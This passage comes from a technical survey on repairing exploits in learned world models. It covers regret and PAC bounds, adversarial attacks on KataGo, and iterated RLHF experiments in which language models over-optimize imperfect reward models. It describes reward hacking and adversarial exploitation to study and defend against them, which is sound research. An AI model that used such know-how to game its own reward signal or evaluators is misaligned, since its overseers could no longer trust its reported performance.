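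*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual definition can also make a problem look harder than it is. Regret should be smaller when the best policy rarely fails. If it fails in 1% of runs, a bound that accounts for this can be a tenth of the ordinary one. For logistic models, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, earlier bounds of this kind contained a factor of about e^S, where S is the largest absolute value the sum can reach. A probability of 1% needs a sum of about −4.6, so S must be at least 4.6 and the factor at least about 100, which cancels the gain.

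Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of such models grows exponentially, so a better proof can't remove the problem. The exponent in their theorem is at most S/4,300, which is enough to show the trend but too small to give a useful figure for models of ordinary size. Their remedy is a *localized* eluder dimension, which counts only surprises from models that are already close to the truth. For logistic models, it is again of order d times a logarithm. The exponential factor remains, but in a part of the bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They prove a similar result for tasks with many steps.

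### Informative plans that optimism never tries

An optimistic learner runs only plans that might be the best. Foster and Rakhlin give an example where this is very wasteful. Suppose a robot has 1,024 possible grips, one of which is best. It can also run 10 diagnostic tests, each revealing one binary digit of the best grip's number but earning less than any grip. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the 10 tests together identify the best grip. The optimistic learner never runs them, because a test isn't the best plan under any model, so it has to try the grips one by one. Posterior sampling has the same problem.

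The G1's developers ran tests of this kind when they probed the simulator through a headset. Foster and Rakhlin's alternative, Estimation-to-Decisions, builds such tests into the choice of plan. In each round, it looks for a random mixture of plans that, whichever model is true, has low expected regret relative to the information the runs would provide. This calculation can be difficult for a large class of models.

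### The cost of trying whatever may be overestimated

An optimistic optimizer scores each plan by the most favourable prediction that the data still allow, so it deliberately favours plans that exploit model errors, which an ordinary optimizer does by accident. For example, if a model that lets the box teleport into the robot's hand is still consistent with the data, the optimistic plan may be to hold out an empty hand. Large gaps between predicted and actual outcomes are therefore normal in early rounds and don't mean that the method is failing.

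The proofs hold despite these failures because LC3 and H-UCRL both reset the system to a fixed starting state before each run, as the person who put the G1's box back on the table did. Sukhija and colleagues prove a similar bound for a single run without resets, in which the learner updates its model only after passing through enough uncertain states. Kakade and colleagues expect that extending LC3 to this case would require stronger assumptions about the system's stability.

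The argument also requires losses to be limited, and it fails if even one can't be undone. Most of the bounds assume that rewards or costs lie in a fixed range. LC3 needs only a limit on the average squared cost of a run, but this limit must hold for every policy the learner might consider. If one policy has a cost of 10,000 per run and the rest have costs of about 1, the bound is about 10,000 times as large as it would be without that policy.

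A plan's optimistic score depends only on the most favourable remaining model. Suppose one of a thousand remaining models predicts a value of 70 for the squeeze, while the other 999 predict that it will break the arm, with a penalty of 10,000. If no model predicts a value above 60 for any other plan, the learner will choose the squeeze. Methods for real trials therefore restrict the search to plans that all the remaining models predict are safe.

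## Whether patching exploits one at a time ever ends

When regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, but the losses may never stop. Suppose a learner loses 1 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 in every other round. Its regret after T rounds is about √T, but it keeps having bad rounds forever. Whether a learner's losses eventually stop depends on which models it can choose from and how much each failure rules out.

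### Removing models one at a time

Runs must eventually stop contradicting the current model if nothing is random and the true system is one of a finite list of models. Each contradiction rules out at least the current model, and no run rules out the true one, so a list of a million models allows at most 999,999 contradictions.

Some problems reach this limit. Suppose a robot has a million possible grips, only one of which lifts the box, and each model predicts that a different grip is the one that works. Each failed grip rules out only one model, so in the worst case the robot fails 999,999 times.

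On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a grip will hold, a learner makes far fewer wrong predictions if it predicts whatever most of the remaining models predict. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half the models. A million models shrink to at most 500,000 after one mistake, 250,000 after two and one after 19. Identifying one model among a million takes about as much information as answering 20 yes-or-no questions, and each mistake supplies at least one answer's worth.

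However, voting doesn't find the right grip. For any given grip, 999,999 of the million models predict failure, so the vote predicts failure for every grip. A planner that follows the vote never tries one, so it makes no mistakes but also never lifts the box. An optimistic planner does find the right grip, but it may fail 999,999 times first.

### Learners that say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposes a learner that can decline to predict. In this framework, called KWIK after the title, an opponent picks a question at each step. The learner must either answer to within a tolerance ε or say "I don't know", and if it says "I don't know", it sees the result. One wrong answer fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on how often the learner says "I don't know".

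As with the no-regret guarantees, a limit that holds against an opponent also holds against an optimizer that seeks out the model's mistakes.

For a finite list of models without randomness, the learner makes a prediction only when all the remaining models give the same one. Each "I don't know" means that at least two models give different predictions, so the observed outcome rules out at least one, and the limit on these responses is again the number of models minus one. In Li and colleagues' example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times before it can predict whether any group will fight. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group might need to see all 1,048,576 groups.

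Randomness raises the limit because one result is no longer enough to answer a question. Li and colleagues' formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), gives the number of trials for estimating the probability that a grip holds, where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 185 trials for an error of at most 0.1 and 738 for an error of at most 0.05.

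A planner can use these answers by treating everything unknown as favourable. In another of their examples, an agent travels repeatedly through a small network of roads. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary fit to that trip can set every weight to 1, which predicts a cost of 14 for both other routes, so the agent takes the middle route forever, even though the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner can tell that the data determine the cost of the bottom route but not the top one, so it tries the top. Each suboptimal trip the learner makes reveals something new about the weights, and with three weights it makes at most three such trips.

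Forbidding mistakes can make a learner say "I don't know" far more often. In the million-grip problem, a learner that may not be wrong has to say it about each new grip until it finds the one that works. If the learner may be wrong once, it can predict failure every time, and its single mistake identifies the working grip.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, works out the limits between these extremes. Suppose there are a million models and the learner is allowed one mistake. On each question, the basic method counts the models in the minority. If there are fewer than 1,000, it goes with the majority. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the correct answer then rules out at least 1,000 models, which can happen at most 1,000 times. If the method goes with the majority and is wrong, fewer than 1,000 models remain, and the learner can remove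 them one by one by saying "I don't know" instead of risking another mistake. The total number of "I don't know" answers stays below 2,000, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers that limit to about 1,414.

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the old puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, where each mistake is a broken egg. For a robot, a mistake is a plan that fails unexpectedly, and "I don't know" is a reason to test the plan slowly with a person standing by. A team that can accept even one or two unexpected failures needs far fewer of these careful tests. But the general method Sayedi and colleagues propose has to count all the models, which takes too much computation when there are very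 many.

### Counting every bad round

Real systems are random and usually have infinitely many possible models, so learners can't finish by ruling out every wrong one. They may still be able to stop making large mistakes.

One common guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), holds with probability at least 1 − δ and limits how many rounds can ever lose more than a chosen ε. But the learner may still lose slightly less than ε in every round. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that such a learner can behave arbitrarily at any accuracy other than the one it was tuned for. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) introduced a stronger guarantee, *uniform-PAC*, which limits the number of rounds that lose more than ε, for every ε at once. A learner that meets it converges to the best policy with high probability.

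Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, proved this for learned transition models. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of runs that lose more than ε, over all time, is at most

H³ · d_K · d_E / ε².

Here H is the number of steps in a run, and d_K and d_E are the Kolmogorov and eluder dimensions from the regret bounds. The result assumes that the true system is in the class and that the learner can find the most favourable model.

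The square comes from how the learner stores its data, which is easiest to see when each round is a single decision worth between 0 and 1. The learner plans optimistically and files each result by how widely the remaining models disagreed about it. The first file holds results on which the models differed by more than 1/2, the second those above 1/4, the third those above 1/8, and so on. Each file can hold only so many results, because those results eventually rule out models that disagree that much. This limit grows fourfold from one file to the next.

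With optimistic planning, a decision can lose more than ε only if the models disagreed about it by more than ε. For ε = 0.1, every such decision goes into one of the first four files, whose capacities are proportional to 4, 16, 64 and 256, or 340 in total. For ε = 0.05, the fifth file adds 1,024, for a total of 1,364. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the limit on the number of bad rounds, with the logarithms adding slightly more. Reducing ε to a tenth multiplies the limit by about a hundred.

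The guarantee limits the number of bad rounds, but not when they occur. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a uniform-PAC learner can still choose a very bad policy in some extremely late round. If the theorem permits 10,000 bad runs and a robot has had 9,000, it could still have another 1,000 after a million good runs in a row.

### When no model in the class fits

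Everything so far assumes a realizable problem. Without that assumption, correcting a model in one place can make it wrong in another.

Suppose a robot has to move a ball from one end of a table to the other. Rolling it along the left or right edge is quick and worth 10 if the ball stays on the table. Carrying it is slower and worth 6. The robot's model describes the table with a single number, its sideways tilt. The real table is slightly domed, so a ball rolled along either edge falls off.

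| | Left edge | Right edge | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: table tilts right | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Model: table tilts left | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Model: table is flat | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Real table | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The robot starts with a model that tilts right, so it rolls the ball along the left edge and loses it. Refitting changes the tilt to the left. That explains the fall, but the model now predicts that the right edge is safe, so the robot loses the next ball there. With one fall on each side, the tilt that fits best is zero, and both edges look safe. The next fall changes the tilt, and the one after that returns it to zero. The robot can go on losing balls forever without trying to carry one, even though it keeps all its data and refits correctly each time.

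A learner that removes every model contradicted by a run would have none left after two falls. Li and colleagues use an empty list as a test, since it proves that the true system was never on the list. A learner that always takes the best fit never runs out of models, but its training error stays high, which Ross and Bagnell treat as a sign that the model class is too small. Here, adding a second number for the table's curvature fixes the problem, and the learner can then tell from the same two falls that both edges are unsafe.

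An empty list isn't certain to appear, however, because the remaining models may all share a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can.

### Patches that stay local

A large enough model class avoids this problem, but a model flexible enough to correct any one spot without affecting the rest may also learn nothing about the rest from that correction.

Suppose six numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, describe a box's position and orientation. If each patch corrects the model only within a cell with sides of 0.1, each axis has ten cells, and covering the whole space takes 10⁶, or a million, patches. At one minute per trial, that is almost two years of nonstop work. Halving the sides of the cells multiplies the number of patches by 2⁶, to 64 million. The state of Ross and Bagnell's helicopter has 21 numbers, so covering it with cells with sides of 0.1 would take 10²¹ patches.

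A planner doesn't need every error in the space corrected, because most errors make a plan look worse or don't affect it. But if only one cell in a hundred contains an error that makes a bad plan look better than every good one, that still leaves 10,000 exploits, and an optimizer will move to another as soon as someone patches the one it is using.

The number of tests needed depends more on how much the learner can infer from each one than on the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues consider a learner that has to predict the distance from any point to a hidden target. In six dimensions, without noise, it needs at most seven measurements to predict every distance exactly, because each one narrows down where the target can be. A learner that inferred less from each test could need a million in the same space.

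Editing a rule makes a broad correction, as in the distance example, but a neural network's correction may be equally broad or cover only a single cell. Seven rounds of repair for the G1 would have been hopeless if each recording had corrected only its own cell.

### Why program synthesis can prove it has finished

Computer scientists use a similar loop, called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), to write programs. A synthesizer proposes a program that works on all the examples collected so far. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to the examples and the synthesizer tries again.

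As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes, the verifier typically uses a logic solver to check whether any input violates the specification. If none does, the program is correct for every input and the loop stops. A real trial checks only one plan, so a loop of real trials can stop finding errors while many remain.

Even with a perfect verifier, the loop may not end. Jha and Seshia (2015) show in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that it terminates if there are finitely many candidate programs and each counterexample removes at least one, but that it isn't guaranteed to terminate if there are infinitely many. Choosing counterexamples more carefully doesn't necessarily help. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) reports that always supplying the smallest counterexample doesn't let the loop solve any class of problems it couldn't solve with arbitrary ones.

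Suppose a learner is trying to find the weight at which a grip slips. It knows the weight is between 0 and 1 kilogram, and the true value is one third. The learner always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range, and the verifier returns a weight for which that guess predicts the wrong outcome. The learner may never guess exactly one third, so the loop can run forever. But each counterexample removes at least half of the remaining range, so ten are enough to bring the guess within a gram of the true value.

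Jha and Seshia also give a lower limit on the number of examples needed, the *teaching dimension*. This is how many examples a helpful teacher who already knows the answer must show to identify the hardest program in the class. In the million-grip problem, one example is enough, because the teacher can show the grip that works. But if it is also possible that no grip works, the teacher has to show all million failures in that case. Proving that a simulator has no exploit is similarly much harder than proving that it has one, unless the structure of the problem connects one case to another.

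### Why some exploit usually remains

The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concern the exploits that remain in a model, whatever method produced it. They exclude two special cases. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same value. An *equivalent* model ranks all policies in their true order, even if its values are wrong, like the earlier model that overrates everything by 10.

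The main theorem covers policy sets that include some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. If the real values on such a set aren't all the same, any non-trivial model that isn't equivalent to the real system has an exploit. Predicting a tie between two policies whose real values differ doesn't count as an exploit, but the theorem implies that a model with even this kind of error also reverses the order of some pair.

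The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy has two probabilities that the optimizer can adjust. In the model, raising the first by 0.01 adds 1 to the value, and changing the second has no effect. In reality, raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.8, and raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.6. If the optimizer raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.02, the new policy is an exploit, because the value rises by 1 in the model but changes by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 in reality.

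Such a change exists wherever the directions of fastest improvement in the model and in reality differ, so avoiding one requires the directions to match throughout the set. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions match in any small region, they match for all policies, and the model must be equivalent.

The theorem still holds if we consider only the policies within a fixed distance of the best one, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. But the harm can be small. If every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best real value, switching from one to another can't lower the real value by more than 0.1. The theorem proves that exploits exist, but not that an optimizer will find them or that they matter.

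For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies allows an imperfect reward formula that is still informative and can't be hacked. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by example that this guarantee doesn't carry over to models. Their example has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, another in neither, and the third in only one. Whatever the transitions are, the first policy does best and the second does worst. Every model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so no imperfect model exists for the guarantee to cover.

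This example rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that all finite sets are exploitable, and none of its models has an exploit. Which finite sets are safe remains an open question. Developers can avoid the question for a short list of finished policies by running each one in reality. They can't do that for every fixed rule in a problem with 10,000 states and 10 actions, because there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such rules.

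The proofs cover systems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly apply to a robot with continuous motion. They also assume a fixed model, whereas refitting the model can remove any particular exploit. But other exploits remain as long as the refitted model isn't equivalent to reality.

### How far ahead a model can safely plan

The picture improves under the milder definition of an exploit, which counts a reversal only if both differences exceed ε. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no such reversal exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

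½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

They call this the *safe horizon*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is now the model's largest transition error across all states and actions, measured in total variation as in the simulation lemma.

If the model values one policy above another by more than ε, but the other is actually better by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one policy's value must therefore be off by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's exact version of the simulation lemma gives the horizon below which an error that large can't occur.

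| Largest transition error | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 10.6 steps | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 steps | 101 steps |

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Doubling the horizon then requires reducing the model error to a quarter of its value. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is when estimating a single probability, this takes 16 times as much data.

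No better formula is possible without further assumptions, because some models reach the limit exactly. Suppose the robot can hold a box with either hand and earns 1 per step while it holds it. The model predicts that the right hand never slips and the left slips with probability 0.001 per step, but the reverse is true. At a horizon of 100, the model's estimates are 100 for the right hand and 91 for the left, while the real values are 91 and 100, so an error of 0.001 in each slip probability is enough to reverse a 9-point difference.

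The formula also shows why patching large errors one at a time can seem to achieve nothing. It depends on the worst error anywhere. When a simulated box teleports into an empty hand, the model puts all its probability on the wrong next state, so the error is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps. If a simulator has a thousand such faults and its developers repair 999, the guaranteed horizon is still 2 steps. The policies developers actually use may have improved greatly, but the guaranteed horizon doesn't reflect that because the formula covers every possible policy.

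Developers can instead shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ. But the planner then gives little weight to later rewards, so it may reject a careful approach to the box because the lift comes too late.

### An ending within a tolerance

Developers can't expect to remove every exploit from a learned simulator, because that would require it to rank every policy correctly. They can realistically aim to eliminate failures worse than a chosen threshold. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of such failures is finite. A robot simulator doesn't exactly meet the conditions of their theorem, so the result is a reason to try this with robots but doesn't guarantee success.

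The tolerance should depend on the task. If a failed grasp wastes only a few seconds, accepting a few more failures can make most of the trials unnecessary, since each halving of the tolerance may quadruple the number of bad rounds.

Developers can also end the process by stopping optimization. Once a policy has passed its real trials and they stop changing it, the simulator's remaining exploits can't affect it, because optimization is no longer searching for them. The policy can still fail in situations the trials didn't cover. If someone later optimizes a new policy in the same simulator, the search for exploits starts again, and the old policy's record is little help in predicting what it will find.

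## Judging whether a model has been repaired enough

A team can usually show that its latest policy works and that the old exploits no longer do, even if the next optimizer would quickly find a new exploit in its simulator. To test a team's claim that it has fixed the exploits, a reviewer can run four checks, in the order below.

### The prediction gap over the rounds

For each round, the reviewer compares the model's predicted return for the new policy with the real return. The gap should shrink while the real return rises or holds steady. A small gap with a mediocre real return may only mean the planner has settled on behavior the model predicts well, like the robot that kept lifting the box by its handle when scooping was better.

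It takes many real runs to measure a gap. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 across runs, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 6, so a fall in the gap from 10 to 4 could easily be chance. Measuring the gap to within 4 points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 runs.

The optimizer also has to search equally thoroughly in every round. Starting it from the previous round's policy saves computing time, as Ross and Bagnell noted, but makes the gap a weaker test because the search may stay close to plans that the last refit corrected.

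### A fresh search by a stronger optimizer

Next, the reviewer freezes the model and searches it for exploits with a different optimizer and more compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of test for agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each agent, trained a new opponent against it, and also had people try to beat it. They concluded that it is hard to use existing methods to produce agents that such opponents can't exploit.

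The length of the search matters too. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports attacks on image classifiers that ran for 10 to 500 steps. Some defences leave a classifier's weaknesses in place but distort the gradient that an attack follows, so short attacks fail and longer ones succeed. A refit could obstruct a gradient-based planner in the same way, so the reviewer should also use an optimizer that samples plans.

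Once an optimizer has found one exploit that scores well, it is unlikely to search for others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that instead collects many different situations in which an agent fails. A reviewer could search a simulator for a variety of exploits in the same way.

Before trusting a search that finds no exploits in the repaired model, the reviewer should run the same search on the unrepaired model to check that it finds the known ones. If it finds one in only 20% of runs, the probability that ten runs on the repaired model would all find nothing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if the repair changed nothing.

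### Old exploits and plans that nobody patched

The third check replays every earlier exploit in the repaired model to show whether a later refit has undone an earlier repair. Passing it is only weak evidence that the model can withstand close variants of those exploits. An adversary (a program trained only to beat one opponent) beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. After months of training on such positions, KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the patched network, it won 47% of games even with KataGo searching before every move, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The reviewer should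 therefore also have an optimizer try to improve each old exploit.

The last check measures the model's accuracy on plans not used in the repair. One way to do this is to refit the model without any recordings from one round and see whether it predicts how that round's exploits fail. If it does, the repairs generalize beyond the cases that prompted them. The sample should also include good plans, because a repair can make the model too pessimistic, as happened slightly with VLAW's simulator.

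### What a clean run proves

Suppose the reviewer runs 300 independent searches, tries each resulting plan on the real system and finds no exploit. If each search had a 1% chance of producing an exploit, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of searches produce an exploit.

If 300 independent searches find no exploit, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at which searches find one is about 1%. For large numbers of clean searches, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of searches, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Ten clean searches rule out only rates above 26%. If one of the 300 searches finds an exploit, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Patching that exploit doesn't bring the limit back to 1%, because refitting produces a different model and the count has to start again.

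The searches also have to be independent. If all 300 start from the same policy and end at nearly the same plan, they provide little more evidence than one search. Dividing them equally among three optimizers gives more variety, but then the limit for each optimizer is about 3%.

Even with independent searches, the 1% limit applies only to the optimizer tested and the amount of searching it did. Suppose each search draws 1,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest predicted return, and that any exploit among them would be picked. A search of 100,000 plans is equivalent to 100 of these searches. If each smaller search has a 1% chance of finding an exploit, the larger one has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

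| Plans compared in one search | Highest exploit rate that the 300 clean searches allow |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The true rate may be far lower than this year's figure, but a team that plans to use a hundred times as much compute next year can't rely on that figure. Optimizers that learn as they search may make the problem worse, since they can find nothing for a long time and then improve quickly once they find a lead. The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* imply that no number of clean searches can show that every exploit is gone.

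### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeated repair could remove KataGo's weakness. They began with a 2022 network that lost 97% of its games against the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games or used up a fixed budget. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

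KataGo's playing strength depends on its *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. With a moderate amount of search, the final network lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate networks. It used less than 5% of the compute used for the final network, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A reviewer who tested only with this adversary at 4,096 visits would have passed a network that the ninth adversary could still beat at 65,536.

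Three of the repairs looked successful because the adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat. But the ninth adversary beat those networks too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck during training, so KataGo had not become more robust in those rounds.

All nine adversaries used some form of the ring attack, varying the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's corrections did not carry over well from one to the next. A new type of network, a vision transformer, had the same weakness and lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits.

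KataGo's developer has also kept adding positions from known attacks to its regular training. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new adversary won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The developer added positions from that attack, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the same number of visits. The adversaries were different, so this rise doesn't show that KataGo got worse, but the patches had not removed the vulnerability. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately messy moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though the article gives no game records.

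*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations of attack and defence on a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, the defenders recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted to the end. For the humanoid, the researchers also ran the attacks without any defence and excluded from scoring those that caused no disruption, so that a weak attack could not count as a successful defence. They did only one eight-generation run on each platform, so another run might have gone differently.

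### How far the Go record applies to world models

Ha and Schmidhuber use the term *adversarial policy* for a policy that fools a learned model. Like a Go adversary, a policy optimizer can query a frozen target without limit and keep whatever scores well. The Go results therefore give good reason to doubt that handling old exploits makes a model safe from new ones.

Developers of a world model have an easier task than developers of a Go program in two ways. They can choose the optimizer and stop it early, while the Go developers can't choose their program's opponents. The optimizer also isn't designed to make the model fail, and it often gets a higher return from a plan that really works than from exploiting the model's errors. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the contest between agent and model as easing over the course of training.

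KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead can expose a mistake in the network's judgment. But a robot's planner that looks further ahead in a faulty simulator builds on the simulator's mistakes. Extra search protected KataGo against some attacks, but it may lead a robot's planner to more exploits. Exploits found in a robot simulator are also harder to check, because each check requires a real-world trial rather than another game of Go.

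### Four rounds of reward-model repair

Developers of language models use a similar loop. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical failure, over-optimization, in which true quality improves at first, then often declines even though the reward model's scores keep rising.

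Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked this failure over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, stood in for human judges. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. A 70-million-parameter reward model trained on these choices, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The team ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

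The repairs helped a great deal. After the first round, language models that had moved far from their starting point had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at similar distances in the versions that restarted the language model from its original state each time. The best of these versions trained the reward model on data from all rounds, rather than on only the newest data or a fixed-size sample. For most versions, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds in every version.

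Wolf and colleagues found that the average gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold model's scores narrowed from round to round. They also compared the full distributions of these scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. The two distributions became more alike at first, but in every round they diverged again once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. A reviewer should therefore separately check the gap for the most heavily optimized policies, because an average can hide it.

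The language model's starting point in each round also mattered, because a better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. When the policy continued from the previous round's version, it over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The same loop applies to world models, but the number of rounds they need can't be inferred from this experiment. The experiment strictly concerns reward hacking, because the errors were in the reward. A reward model also scores each response once, whereas a simulator's errors accumulate over many steps, and the gold model could judge any response easily and without risk. On the other hand, a robot's run records every state, which provides much more information than one choice between two responses. The G1's developers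 did not report a prediction gap for each round, so their repair can't be compared with the experiment round by round.

### When to stop

Theorems about whether the loop ends don't give a usable stopping point for a large neural simulator, so developers need practical rules, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Stop when | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|
| The gap for a new policy stays below a set tolerance for several rounds | Later optimizers will search no harder than these did |
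| A set number of independent searches find nothing | Later searches will resemble the ones in the test |
| Further rounds bring no improvement | The model has few harmful errors left, and the repair method has not simply reached its limit |
| The search budget runs out | Most exploits turn up within that budget |
| Refitting no longer changes the model | The new recordings covered the errors that matter |

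The third rule failed in Go, where training stopped each time KataGo's win rate levelled off, but a new attack still succeeded. A fixed budget is easier to defend if the team can show how the results changed during the search. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), an attacker revises its strategy for ten rounds against a frozen opponent. The researchers record the opponent's worst round and judge ten rounds enough to estimate how exploitable most of the methods are. Reporting the worst round is safer than reporting the last, because an attacker's later strategies can be weaker than its earlier ones.

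The fifth rule describes what Wolf and colleagues call a *performatively stable* model. If developers optimize a policy against such a model, collect data from the policy and refit, they get the same model back. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to reach a stable model quickly only under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the policy's data. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a small change in the model can greatly change which policy is best. Even a stable model is accurate only on the kind of data its own policy produces, so a stronger optimizer may still find an exploit elsewhere.

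For a simulator that people will keep using, it seems best to require a small gap over several rounds, then a set number of clean searches with at least as much compute as any later user will have. If someone later uses more compute than those searches did, the approval should lapse.

A team can meet any of these rules without having repaired much, sometimes because new exploits have replaced the old ones. After KataGo trained on ring positions, a new adversary beat its December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits using an unrelated exploit in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. In generations 5 and 6 of the robot experiments, the attackers began to target the new defence. Counting closed exploits would not reveal this, so the reviewer should track the total loss that a new search for exploits can cause, whatever its source.

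The gap may shrink because the optimizer has grown weaker, even though the model is no better. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that developers with a limited budget have to cut each opponent's training short. Wolf and colleagues warn that a policy carried over from round to round can lose its randomness and almost stop changing, which leaves little optimization in later rounds. To check for a weaker optimizer, developers can rerun the latest one on the first round's model, where it should still find the old exploits.

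The most common reason a repair falsely appears to succeed is probably that the test was drawn from the repair data. KataGo's final network, for example, did far better against the adversaries it had trained against than against the next one. A reviewer who sees no results against a new adversary should ask who chose the test plans and when, and whether any recording of those plans, or of close variants, went into the refit.

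## Checking plans on better simulators before a real trial

A reviewer who runs 300 searches on a repaired model may have to try 300 plans on the real system. Teams with several simulators can discard many of those plans without a real trial. *Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning* arranges the simulators in a chain from the fastest to the most accurate, and a plan reaches the next simulator only if it still looks best in the one before. The method also uses results from each simulator to correct the one below it, so the repair loop runs inside the chain.

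### When to change simulators

Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, introduced a learner that chooses which simulator to use next. Level 1 is the simulator that takes the fewest resources to run, and the top level is the real system. At each level the learner plans optimistically and follows the KWIK rule, treating an action as unknown until it has tried it often enough.

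The learner moves up a level once the action that looks best is already known at the current one. In tasks with many states, it waits for a long run of consecutive known states, since an unexplored one may lie several steps ahead. It moves down when it has learned something new at the current level and the action that now looks best is still unknown at the level below, where testing it takes fewer resources.

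The learner adds a margin β to an action's value at the level below and uses the sum as an upper bound on the action's value at the current level. It also passes measured results down to replace the lower simulator's own predictions. If certain settings make the real car spin out, the learner returns to the lower simulator and plans again as if those settings failed there too.

The method requires that, for every state and action,

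value at the upper level ≤ value at the lower level + β.

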